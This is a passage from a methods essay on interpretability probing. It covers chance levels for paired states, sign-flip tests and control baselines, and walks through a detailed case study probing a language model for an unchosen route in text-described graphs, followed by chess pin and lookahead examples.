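- If they are always the same, paired chance is 0.
- If they are always opposite, paired chance is 0.5.

Accuracy per state doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is 0.5 in all three cases. If R is the number of pairs with both answers right and W the number with both wrong, out of N pairs,

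accuracy per state = ½ + (R − W) / 2N

Paired accuracy counts only R, so it can look good even when W is just as large. Sion found this mistake in simulations and switched to accuracy per state before collecting the activations.

The researcher can use a *sign-flip test* to judge whether the result could be luck. For each family, she subtracts 0.5 from the accuracy per state. If the probe has no information about the labels, a family result of +0.25 is as likely as −0.25, because swapping the two labels in every pair of the family reverses the sign. She flips the signs of the family results in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as high as the one she observed.

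Here are two invented probes, tested on eight families of two pairs each:

| | Probe 1 | Probe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both right | 8 | 9 |
| Pairs with one right | 1 | 6 |
| Pairs with both wrong | 7 | 1 |
| Paired accuracy | 50% | 56% |
| Accuracy per state | 53% | 75% |
| Accuracy in each family | 100, 100, 100, 75, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 75, 75, 75, 50, 25 |
| Sign-flip p-value | 0.50 | 0.04 |

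A researcher who assumed a chance level of 0.25 and 16 independent pairs would calculate that a result like Probe 1's occurs by luck only 2.7% of the time, and might announce a discovery. In the sign-flip test, however, half of all combinations do at least as well as Probe 1, while only 10 of the 256 do at least as well as Probe 2.

The test needs at least five families to give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value with five is 1/32. With hundreds of families, a few thousand random combinations are enough. The test can't distinguish the variable from something that always accompanies it, so a probe that detects a forced change instead of the variable will also pass.

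### Comparison probes

Even a score above chance needs to be compared with baselines. One is the score of the raw-input classifier from the audit. Another is the score of a probe fitted on an untrained copy of the network, as in the Leela study. If that probe does nearly as well, training the network contributed little to the information the original probe uses.

For a third comparison, the researcher shuffles the labels. In each family, she randomly either swaps the two labels in every pair or leaves them all unchanged, then repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Accuracy should average 50% on test families whose labels were shuffled the same way, and a clear departure from that suggests a leak. If she tests many layers separately, she needs many shuffles. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and a standard correction for the 21 layers in Yen's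 study raises it to about 0.2. She can avoid the correction by comparing the best layer's score on the real labels with the best layer's score from each shuffle.

Shuffling labels within groups can also control for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, with average AUROC gains of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. A researcher with door pairs could shuffle labels only among states with the same path length.

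*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a different worry, that the probe learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Its *control task* gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural-network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural-network probe, even though they do almost equally well on the real task.

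The Hex study adapted this idea by relabeling the cells of the board. For pins, the researcher could randomly label each square yes or no, then give each position the label of the knight's square. The random labels have to be tied to something that recurs across families, as the squares do. If she gave each family its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen families, and the control would only test for leaks.

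In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that a control task may be too unlike the real task for a fair comparison, since the best strategy for the control task is purely to memorize. Their objection also applies to the knight's square. Selectivity is useful for choosing between types of probe, but a low control score doesn't show that the probe detects pins.

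Random directions are a useful comparison when the test set is small. Yen's conflict probe, trained on a different dataset, reached an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer on 170 claims. At the same layer, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91, so a score of 0.85 would have been weak evidence that the probe worked. After correction for the number of layers, the probe beat the random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew them.

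## A full case: pairs that change only the path not taken

The experiment in *Before the Choice*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, needed nearly all of these checks, and several of them caught a real fault. It is also the source of Sion's 50% limit. It tests whether a language model that picks one of two routes also has activations that contain where the other route would have led. The idea comes from rats. When a rat reaches a difficult junction in a maze, activity in its hippocampus can represent the way ahead along one path and then along the other. Sion needed three designs to get a fair test of this in a language model.

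### The graphs

Each world is a small graph described in text. The model can take action A or action B, and each one starts a separate branch that passes through several states and ends at a reward. The prompt gives only one-step rules, so the model has to chain them to find which action leads to the larger reward. It answers with a single letter. A program traces the graph to get the correct action and every state on both branches, and a second program checks the first.

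With invented rewards, a graph of depth 4 looks like this:

A → c1 → c2 → c3 → end, worth 9

B → u1 → u2 → u3 → end, worth 4

The c states are on the branch the model chooses, and the u states are on the other branch. In the prompt, each state has an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about its place in the graph.

A family has 16 worlds. Two of them are a base graph and a version in which the other action is better. Sion then applied seven edits to each of those two:

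| Edit | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Rename | the labels of the states |
| Swap letters | which branch is called A and which is called B |
| Shuffle | the order of the rules in the prompt |
| Decoy | adds misleading rewards |
| Unchosen branch | the states on that branch, but not the best action |
| Chosen branch | the states on that branch |
| Exchange | swaps further states |

The main test uses the edits to the unchosen branch. Shuffling the rules is a placebo edit because it changes the text but not the graph.

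After three other models failed the competence check, Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, made the right choice in all 40 screening worlds. On a second, independent set, it got 60 out of 60 right at depth 2 but only 48 out of 60 at depth 4, the depth the main test uses. Sion kept only the worlds in which the model chose correctly, so the results don't cover its mistakes.

### A target next to the lowest number

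The first target was the end state of the unchosen branch. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that this state always had the lowest reward in the prompt. The task nearly guarantees this, because a model that chooses correctly rejects the branch with the lower reward. A probe could therefore have identified the target by picking out the smallest number.

Sion therefore moved the target to u2, the second state on the unchosen branch. The probe had to pick u2 out of the six intermediate states, and Sion scored it by paired accuracy. The prompt has no reward next to u2, but a decoder with access to the rules could still find it by starting from the lowest reward and tracing two steps back. The change made the shortcut longer but didn't remove it. Even if the probe had succeeded, Sion couldn't have told whether the model had worked forward from the action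 or backward from the reward.

### A probe that couldn't read labels

Because the labels differ from world to world, an ordinary linear probe with one weight vector per answer wouldn't work. Sion's probe instead compares two vectors. The *query*, z, is the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Each candidate c also has a *key*, e(c), which in this design was the average of the network's input embeddings for the tokens in its label. The probe scores each candidate as

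s(c) = (Uᵀz) · (Vᵀe(c))

and picks the highest. U and V are matrices that the probe learns. In the version that Sion selected, they reduce the query and the key to eight numbers each, and the score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers.

Sion preregistered this part of the study, fixing the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success before analyzing the test data. Sion used 300 families for development and kept another 300 in a sealed test set that could be evaluated only once. To pass, the probe had to beat each of four baselines by a margin whose 95% interval lay entirely above zero. The strongest baseline used no activations, only seven features of the text and the model's own choice of A or B.

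The probe had already scored below that baseline on the development data, by 0.030 to 0.156 in paired accuracy, but the plan didn't allow any changes. On the 293 usable pairs in the test set, the probe got about 6 right (0.020) and the baseline about 57 (0.195). Independent guesses among six candidates would get 1/36 of the pairs right, or about 0.028. The probe clearly beat only one of the four baselines, so the preregistered result was a failure.

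To find out why, Sion went back to the development data. Linear probes could read the model's choice from the activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, and could also read the gap between the rewards. But the query-and-key probe couldn't identify c1, the state that the prompt names as the result of the chosen action. The test is therefore weak evidence about the unchosen branch, because the probe couldn't reliably match an activation to any kind of label. Sion could have found this out before opening the sealed data by first testing the probe on c1.

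### Getting the answer by elimination

The keys were the weak point, because an average of input embeddings contains only a label's spelling. Sion replaced them with activations from the prompt, taken where the model reads each label as the destination of a rule. These keys can also contain information about where the state is in the graph. With them, the probe identified c1 about 96% of the time, and its paired accuracy for u2 reached 0.688.

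That apparent success is ambiguous because the second level of the graph contains only two states, c2 and u2, so anything that identifies c2 also identifies u2 by elimination. Sion built a control that predicted c2 and then answered with the other state, and it scored 0.818. The probe may have been doing the same thing less accurately. Adding more families wouldn't have helped, because c2 and u2 determine each other in every world.

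One of the four original baselines was meant to catch this shortcut by locating four of the other states and choosing between the two that were left. But it used the same uninformative keys as the probe and scored only about 0.020. A baseline built from the same parts as the probe can fail for the same reason, and its low score then makes a shortcut look harmless.

A weak control can make a probe look better than it is. Sion also tried decoders that received the model's choice and the new keys but not the query. One with as many parameters as the probe scored 0.403, which would have made the probe's 0.688 look impressive, but a simpler linear decoder scored 0.571. Sion had already prepared a second sealed test for this design but canceled it before generating the data. All of these results are exploratory because Sion tried many configurations on the same development set.

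### Two rules that trade labels

In the third design, each branch forks after its first state into one continuation that leads to a reward and another that leads to a dead end. The probe has to predict which continuation on the *unchosen* branch leads to the reward. Both candidates are now on the same branch, so knowing the chosen path is no longer enough to determine the answer.

In the early versions, the number of times each label appeared gave away the answer. If state Q leads somewhere and state R doesn't, Q appears in two rules and R in only one. Giving R a successor only moves the problem one step along, because R's successor then appears once while Q's appears twice. Sion found this cue at the second level and again at the third, then added three states to the dead end so that both continuations were equally long.

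Here is part of an invented pair, in which the model chooses A:

| World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|
| B leads to P | B leads to P |
| P leads to Q | P leads to Q |
| P leads to R | P leads to R |
| **Q** leads to S | **R** leads to S |
| **R** leads to T | **Q** leads to T |
| S leads to V, worth 4 | S leads to V, worth 4 |
| T leads to W, worth 0 | T leads to W, worth 0 |

The two middle rules have swapped their first labels. The reward is now behind R instead of Q, but every label appears as often as before. Action B can still earn 4 points, so the best action and the value of each action stay the same. In a game, these are two of the hardest things to keep an edit from changing.

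The keys for Q and R come from the second and third lines, before anything has changed. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma as a decoder-only transformer, so the keys should be the same in both worlds.

Rounding could still make the keys in a pair differ. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found that changing only the number of prompts processed together shifted the activations at the last prompt token by a median of about 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B, an earlier and smaller model. Those runs used bf16, the same 16-bit number format Sion used. Shifts of this size rarely change a probe's verdict, and only 0.076% of verdicts at that position changed in Khatri's study. But the 50% limit holds only if the keys are exactly equal, so Sion compared them bit by bit and found them identical in all 1,000 pairs.

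The limit therefore applies to any decoder g that receives only the model's choice, the two candidates and their keys:

g(A, {Q, R}, K(Q), K(R))

Such a decoder gives the same answer, Q or R, in both worlds, so it is right once per pair. A decoder that partly guesses at random does no better on average, as long as its guesses don't depend on which world it is in.

Any real accuracy above 50% on these pairs must therefore depend on the query, which the model computes after reading the changed rules. This accuracy still wouldn't show that the model had imagined taking action B. The model might have traced the rules back from the reward, or the query might contain some other information about the two changed lines.

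Sion also made pairs in which the changed rules come *before* the lines that supply the keys. In these early-change pairs, the keys can differ between the two worlds, so the 50% limit doesn't apply to the keys.

### Simulating a probe that knows nothing

The first plan for the third design compared paired accuracy with a chance level of 25%. Sion tested this rule on simulated probes that had no information about the answer. When the probes always gave opposite answers in the two worlds, the rule gave a false positive in 100% of the datasets.

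Sion then tested the replacement, which measures accuracy per world and applies a sign-flip test to the family averages. In 5,000 simulated datasets of each kind, it gave a false positive 2.46% of the time when the two guesses were independent and 2.24% when they were opposite, both below the intended limit of 2.5%.

### The results

In the first run, with 2,000 worlds, the probe scored 0.479 on the pairs where the rules change after the keys. But it also failed a positive control, correctly identifying c1 among twelve candidates only 39.9% of the time when the plan required 80%. Sion therefore treated the run as inconclusive.

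Part of the trouble was the choice of layer. Sion had selected layer 56 using scores that were close to chance at every layer, which was little better than picking one at random. At layer 40 the probe found c1 75.2% of the time. Its accuracy there was also still rising with more training data, so Sion generated 3,000 more worlds. This time Sion chose the layer with the best accuracy for c1 on a separate group of families. That criterion doesn't involve the unchosen branch, so it couldn't favor the result Sion was looking for. Layer 40 was again the best, and Sion scored the probe on 200 new families.

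| What the probe had to find | Accuracy | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, among twelve candidates | 0.886 | 0.855–0.915 | control with a preregistered threshold |
| Chosen continuation | 0.756 | 0.720–0.795 | preregistered control |
| Unchosen continuation, rules change after the keys | 0.521 | 0.480–0.557 | exploratory |
| Unchosen continuation, rules change before the keys | 0.703 | 0.648–0.758 | exploratory |

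The probe passed both controls, but its score of 0.521 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18, 141 families). Chance is very unlikely to explain the score of 0.703 (p < 0.0001, 118 families).

In the early-change pairs, the full probe seems to need something in the individual query as well as something in the keys. Sion later tested a decoder that received only the keys, and it scored 0.445. Another control, which combined the keys with the average query for the action the model had chosen, scored 0.517. However, Sion trained these controls on a mixture of pairs, and they might do better if trained on early-change pairs alone.

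There was no sealed test of the third design. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, a test with 600 families would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it, so Sion stopped there. The failure of the first probe is therefore the only confirmatory result about the unchosen branch. (Money wasn't the obstacle, since the cloud computing for the whole project cost about $4.24.)

### Why 0.521 doesn't mean the information is absent

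The positive controls are easier than the task they are meant to validate. In some settings of the second design, a decoder given only the model's choice and the contextual keys found c1 perfectly. The probe could therefore pass that control by reading only A or B from the query and getting the remaining information from the keys. In the late-change pairs, the keys can't supply that information, because the model computes them before it reads anything that distinguishes Q's role from R's. The query has to identify one of the two by its name or its place in the text, and the first design had already shown that this kind of probe can perform poorly on names.

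A fairer control would test the chosen continuation with identical keys. Sion found 26 families where this happened by chance, and the probe scored 0.712 on them, while the controls without a query scored exactly 0.50. So the probe can sometimes do what the late-change pairs require. The model may keep the details of the branch it chooses more accessible than those of the other one. But Sion selected these families after seeing the data, the interval runs from 0.596 to 0.827, and the late ordering was enforced only on the unchosen branch.

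A variable can also be present at the last prompt token but very hard to read. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten versions of each arithmetic question in a set, changing only the last digit of one number. At the last prompt token, a standard probe identified the digit 12% to 27% of the time in four language models, where chance is 10%. Subtracting the average activation of the ten versions before probing raised average accuracy to at least 79% in every model. The digit was present in the activations, but its effect was small compared with the differences between questions. Even with 45,249 training questions, the best standard probe reached only 52%.

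One could do the same with Sion's pairs by subtracting the average of the two queries in each pair and fitting the probe to what is left. A positive result would need careful interpretation, though, because Shalev Merin found that even a color word in an irrelevant sentence left a readable trace at the last token.

The last token may also be a poor place to look. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) used a very similar probe on models that were reasoning in writing. Just before a model first named a wrong candidate, the probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The eventual answer was easier to read in a different setting with another model and another kind of probe, so this isn't a general rule. But Sion's query comes from the moment before the model writes "A" or "B", and the activation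 there may mostly serve to produce that letter. The model also no longer needs the difference between Q and R, since action B has the same payoff either way.

To measure what their probe could miss, Han and colleagues also added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. Their probe still detected it at a tenth of full strength. Sion could add a signal for Q or R in the late-change queries and report the weakest one that the probe detects. This would only show sensitivity to that kind of signal, but it would help readers interpret the 0.521.

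Other work suggests that a network can retain information about a route it doesn't use. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs that each had two correct routes and one decoy. They compressed the activations from the whole prompt into a short code and measured how much information it shared with each route. When a model with ordinary next-token training solved a short problem, the code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model hadn't used as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45.

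This result doesn't contradict Sion's, because these models were trained on the task itself and the unused route was as good as the one they took. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used activations from every position in the prompt, while Sion's query comes from a single token. A follow-up could take queries from several positions after the changed rules and place those rules late on both branches, so that the chosen and unchosen continuations are tested in the same way.

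## What a probe result on edited states supports

Suppose a probe does well on pairs of chess positions that differ in whether a knight is pinned. A researcher might take the result as support for any of four claims:

1. Something that separates the pinned positions from the others is readable from the activations.
2. That something is the pin, and not a broader property (a rook in line with the king) or an accompanying one (the knight's lack of moves).
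3. The network uses the information when it evaluates positions or chooses moves.
4. All of this also holds in ordinary games.

Each claim needs its own evidence. *Playing Dumb*, for instance, distinguishes whether a probe can decode a concept from whether the network uses that concept to choose moves.

### A pin probe that beat its baselines

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) shows that one of these claims can hold when another fails. It studies how a 270-million-parameter transformer, which Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without searching through continuations, represents absolute pins, where the pinned piece shields its own king. The abstract compares the results but gives no accuracies or effect sizes, so it is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for estimating how serious the problem is.

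A linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines did: a probe on the raw board, a probe on an untrained model, and a probe trained on random labels. This is good evidence that pins can be read from the model's activations and that training made them easier to read.

The result is weaker evidence that the probe detects pins specifically. Suppose the network computed only whether an enemy rook, bishop or queen is in line with the king. A linear probe on the raw board has one weight for each kind of piece on each square, so it would also detect that alignment poorly. Every absolute pin involves such an alignment, so a probe that detected only the alignment could still beat all three baselines. To rule this out, the researcher needs pairs in which both positions have the same alignment, such as the earlier position with and without a pawn between the rook and the knight.

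Contrasts of this kind can overturn a conclusion that looked secure. *Fork around and find out* (2026), a series of blog posts about the chess network Maia-3, looked for the part of the network that handles forks, which are moves that attack two pieces at once. Switching off one attention head in layer 5 lowered the network's score for knight forks by 2.78 on average, while switching off any other head in that layer changed it by no more than 0.14, so the first head appeared to be a fork detector.

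The researchers then tested forks made by a pawn instead of a knight, and switching off the head changed the score by only 0.10. They also tested knight moves that made no fork. Switching off the head raised the score of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78, so the head normally lowers the scores of such moves. The researchers now think the head scores knight moves by the threats they create. All of their earlier tests had used knight moves, and testing more knight forks would not have revealed the mistake.

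### Changing the output without changing the move

To test whether the network uses pins, the pin study shifted the activations along the direction that separates pinned positions from unpinned ones. This changed the network's predictions of the game's value, but an equally large shift along a placebo direction, for alignment between the king and an enemy slider, changed them more.

The two directions were nearly at right angles, so a hidden component of the pin direction can't explain the placebo's effect. The network's evaluation seems to respond to alignment itself. A change in the output therefore isn't enough to single out pins. The network may still use pins, since alignment may matter in more positions than pins do.

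Random directions are a much easier comparison to beat. The effect of a small shift on the output is roughly proportional to the shift's overlap with the direction to which the output is most sensitive. In n dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of 1/√n with any fixed direction. With 1,000 dimensions, that is about 3%, and 95% of random directions have an overlap below about 6%. Almost any direction that represents something about chess could have a larger overlap.

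A more specific test would involve predicting which outputs a pin should change. If the network registers that Black's knight can't move, it should rate attacking the knight with a White pawn more highly, while its values for most unrelated moves should stay the same. The alignment direction shouldn't produce the same pattern.

The study also found that the network's recommended move rarely changed, even though its predicted value often moved into a different *bucket*, one of the value ranges the network chooses between. Suppose the buckets are one percentage point wide and three moves have winning chances of 62.5%, 55.5% and 48.5%. Lowering each by two points changes all three buckets, but the first move is still the best.

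In both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version, the layer where the probe worked best was not the layer where shifting the activations had the most effect. Information can remain readable after the later layers have stopped using it, so the probe's best layer isn't necessarily the right place to test whether the network uses the information.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found a similar gap in Leela. The researchers applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would choose, and collected 8,648 puzzles that some intermediate layer solved but the network's final output got wrong. A probe could still read the third move of the correct line in these puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle, cutting a single attention link between the squares of the third and first moves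 lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

So the network used the information in the sense that removing it changed a probability, but it still played a different move. Late layers increasingly favored safe moves. When the researchers steered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. Anyone claiming that a network "uses" a variable should therefore specify whether the variable affects a value, a probability or the chosen move.

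A probe can also decode information without evidence that the model uses it. Cruz found that probes could decode the opponent's future moves from Leela's activations, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that those moves affected Leela's choice.

### Look-ahead or learned patterns

A result can support all four claims without showing how the network arrived at the information, which is the main issue in the dispute over Leela. In the puzzle described earlier, the rook later gives checkmate on h4, and Jenner and colleagues take the importance of that square as evidence that Leela looks ahead.

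A commenter on their online post, who later wrote *Evidence against learned search* (2024), objected that Leela may only have learned to recognize patterns that span several moves. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions one at a time, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would do the same damage.

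The commenter proposed a thought experiment to distinguish lookahead from pattern recognition. A network learns to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, but one tactical pattern is removed from the checkmate examples and kept in the best-move examples. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate by following its own predicted moves. One that relies on patterns would miss it, because its training never connected that pattern with mate.

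Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A network might learn the pattern for exact squares, or for its mirror image as well, or for every rook mate, and so on up to a general algorithm. He put Leela somewhere in the middle. He also expected a network to pass the proposed test if the missing pattern was narrow enough, because the two predictions share most of the network.

In his view, the better evidence for look-ahead is that some mechanisms work across many positions. Leela has attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece making the third move and stopped them from passing information from that move's target square to any square except the one the piece came from. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this cut the log odds of the best first move by at least 1.5. That is hard to explain if Leela has memorized each combination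 separately, but a flexible pattern recognizer could also use the same heads across many positions.

The commenter then tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with one winning move. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, and in the mates it solved, its predicted chance of winning was around 40% regardless of depth. One would expect a much higher estimate if Leela had worked out the mate. Jenner answered that the problems may be so hard that Leela often guesses the first move because it looks natural. The weak-network filter on his own dataset was partly meant to prevent such guesses.

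The composed problems suggest that Leela can choose a winning move without working out the win. They don't show that it never looks ahead, and the commenter accepts that a mixture of pattern recognition and look-ahead would fit the results. Edited positions could help if they introduced defenses absent from the network's training data, such as a new kind of piece dropping back to block the mate. But the researcher would need control of the training data to know which defenses were new.

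### From pairs to ordinary positions

Jenner is cautious about how widely the Leela results apply. The filtered set contains only 2.5% of his original puzzles, and puzzles are themselves unusual positions. His informal impression is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, while much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions. To support a claim about ordinary games, a researcher has to run the frozen probe on ordinary games without filtering them by the network's behavior.

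A probe that is accurate on edited pairs can also be wrong about most of the knights it flags as pinned in ordinary games, because half the knights in the pairs are pinned and the share in ordinary games may be much lower. Suppose a probe is right about 95% of pinned knights and 95% of free ones, but only 2% of knights in ordinary games are pinned. Among 10,000 knights from those games, it correctly flags 190 of the 200 that are pinned and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 that aren't, so only 28% of its flags are correct.

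### States the network would never meet

Some edits produce positions that no legal play could reach, and others produce positions that the rules allow but that never appeared in training. Both kinds of edit can break correlations that always hold in ordinary play. In the maze study, heading for the cheese and heading for the corner usually looked the same in training, and Mini and colleagues could only separate them by putting the cheese in places where it had never been during training.

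The main objection to impossible states is that training never shaped the network's response to them. A change in the activations may register only that the position is odd, and a failure may mean only that the unfamiliar input disrupted the network's computation, much as Jenner suspected with the composed problems. A deeper problem is that if two properties always occur together in training, the network may have a single feature for both. An impossible state then shows how that feature behaves in new conditions, which is useful if the agent will face them, but it doesn't show which of the two properties the feature stood for.

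Reachable pairs help to measure the effect of oddness. Suppose creating a pin changes a probe's score by d and making the position impossible changes it by o. A pair with one ordinary member and one impossible member gives

d + o

and collecting more of these pairs won't separate the two. But the researcher can measure o by making positions impossible without touching the pin, for instance by adding a white pawn on a3 while White's pawns are still on a2 and b2. She can also put the same impossible pawns in both members, so that o cancels out.

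Reachable pairs measure d directly. Suppose the mixed pairs give a d of 3.0. If reachable pairs give 2.8, oddness contributes little, and the researcher has some reason to trust impossible states on questions that no reachable pair can answer. If reachable pairs give 0.2, the probe was mostly detecting oddness. If pairs with two impossible members give a very different d from the reachable pairs, the network probably processes impossible states differently, and she shouldn't generalize from them.

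### When a failed probe means something

Early work on Othello-GPT shows why negative probe results call for caution. Linear probes for black, white or empty squares did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board lacked a simple linear form. Later probes that used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" showed that it had one, and Hazineh and colleagues found that the relabeled probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network.

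The two sets of labels contain the same information if you know whose turn it is. But a disc is black exactly when "the disc is mine" and "Black is to move" are both true or both false. A linear rule on those two facts gets at most three of the four cases right, as with the matching teams in the file-permission example. The probe failed because of how the researchers labeled the board, even though the information about the board was present.

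Before giving a negative result much weight, the researcher should try other reasonable definitions of the variable. The model has to pass the competence check, and the probe has to read a layer and position where the information could be. A positive control should be as hard as the real target, and the controls in the graph experiment were easier. The researcher also needs enough data, because an accuracy of 52% with an interval from 47% to 57% makes an accuracy of 65% implausible but does not rule out 55%.

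Even then, she can conclude only that this kind of probe found no signal of a certain size in the places she looked. The model may also do the task without representing the variable. In their definition of a world model, Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the list of moves in a table.

### Reading a table of results

Suppose a researcher trains a pin probe on pairs in which moving a black pawn onto the line between attacker and knight breaks the pin. On new positions, the probe recognizes 94% of pinned knights. She then changes those positions in three ways, with these invented results:

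| Change to a pinned position | Correct answer afterwards | Accuracy afterwards | Average fall in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn moves onto the line | not pinned | 94% | 4.0 |
| Attacker moves off the line | not pinned | 22% | 1.0 |
| Pawn moves next to the line (placebo) | pinned | 20% | 3.1 |

On the pawn pairs, a linear classifier on the raw board scores 71% and a probe on an untrained network scores 68%. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changes the recommended move in 6% of positions, while an equal shift along the average activation difference produced by the placebo edit changes it in 9%.

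The 94% in the first row supports the claim that some difference within the pawn pairs is much easier to read from the trained network than from the board or the untrained network.

The other two rows show that the probe is mostly responding to something other than the pin. Putting the pawn beside the line leaves the pin intact, but it still produces more than three-quarters of the fall in score, and the probe then classifies most of the pinned knights as free. When the attacker moves away, the probe still classifies most of the knights as pinned. Its accuracy on these pairs is 58%, the average of 94% on the original positions and 22% on the edited ones. The probe seems to be detecting a black pawn near the knight.

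A small part of the probe's response may still reflect the pin. Moving the attacker lowers the score by 1.0, and placing a pawn on the line lowers it by 0.9 more than placing one beside it. But both edits that break the pin also give the knight more moves, so mobility could explain these drops. Testing knights that can't move because their own side's pieces occupy every target square would help separate the effect of the pin from that of mobility.

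The patching result doesn't support the claim that the network uses pins to choose its moves, since the placebo direction changes more of them. The table also doesn't support claims about ordinary games, because it contains none. The network may still represent pins, since a probe trained on one kind of edit could do well by detecting only the pawn. The researcher's next step is to train on both ways of breaking the pin, include the placebo positions with their correct labels, and test on pairs in which the king moves off the line.
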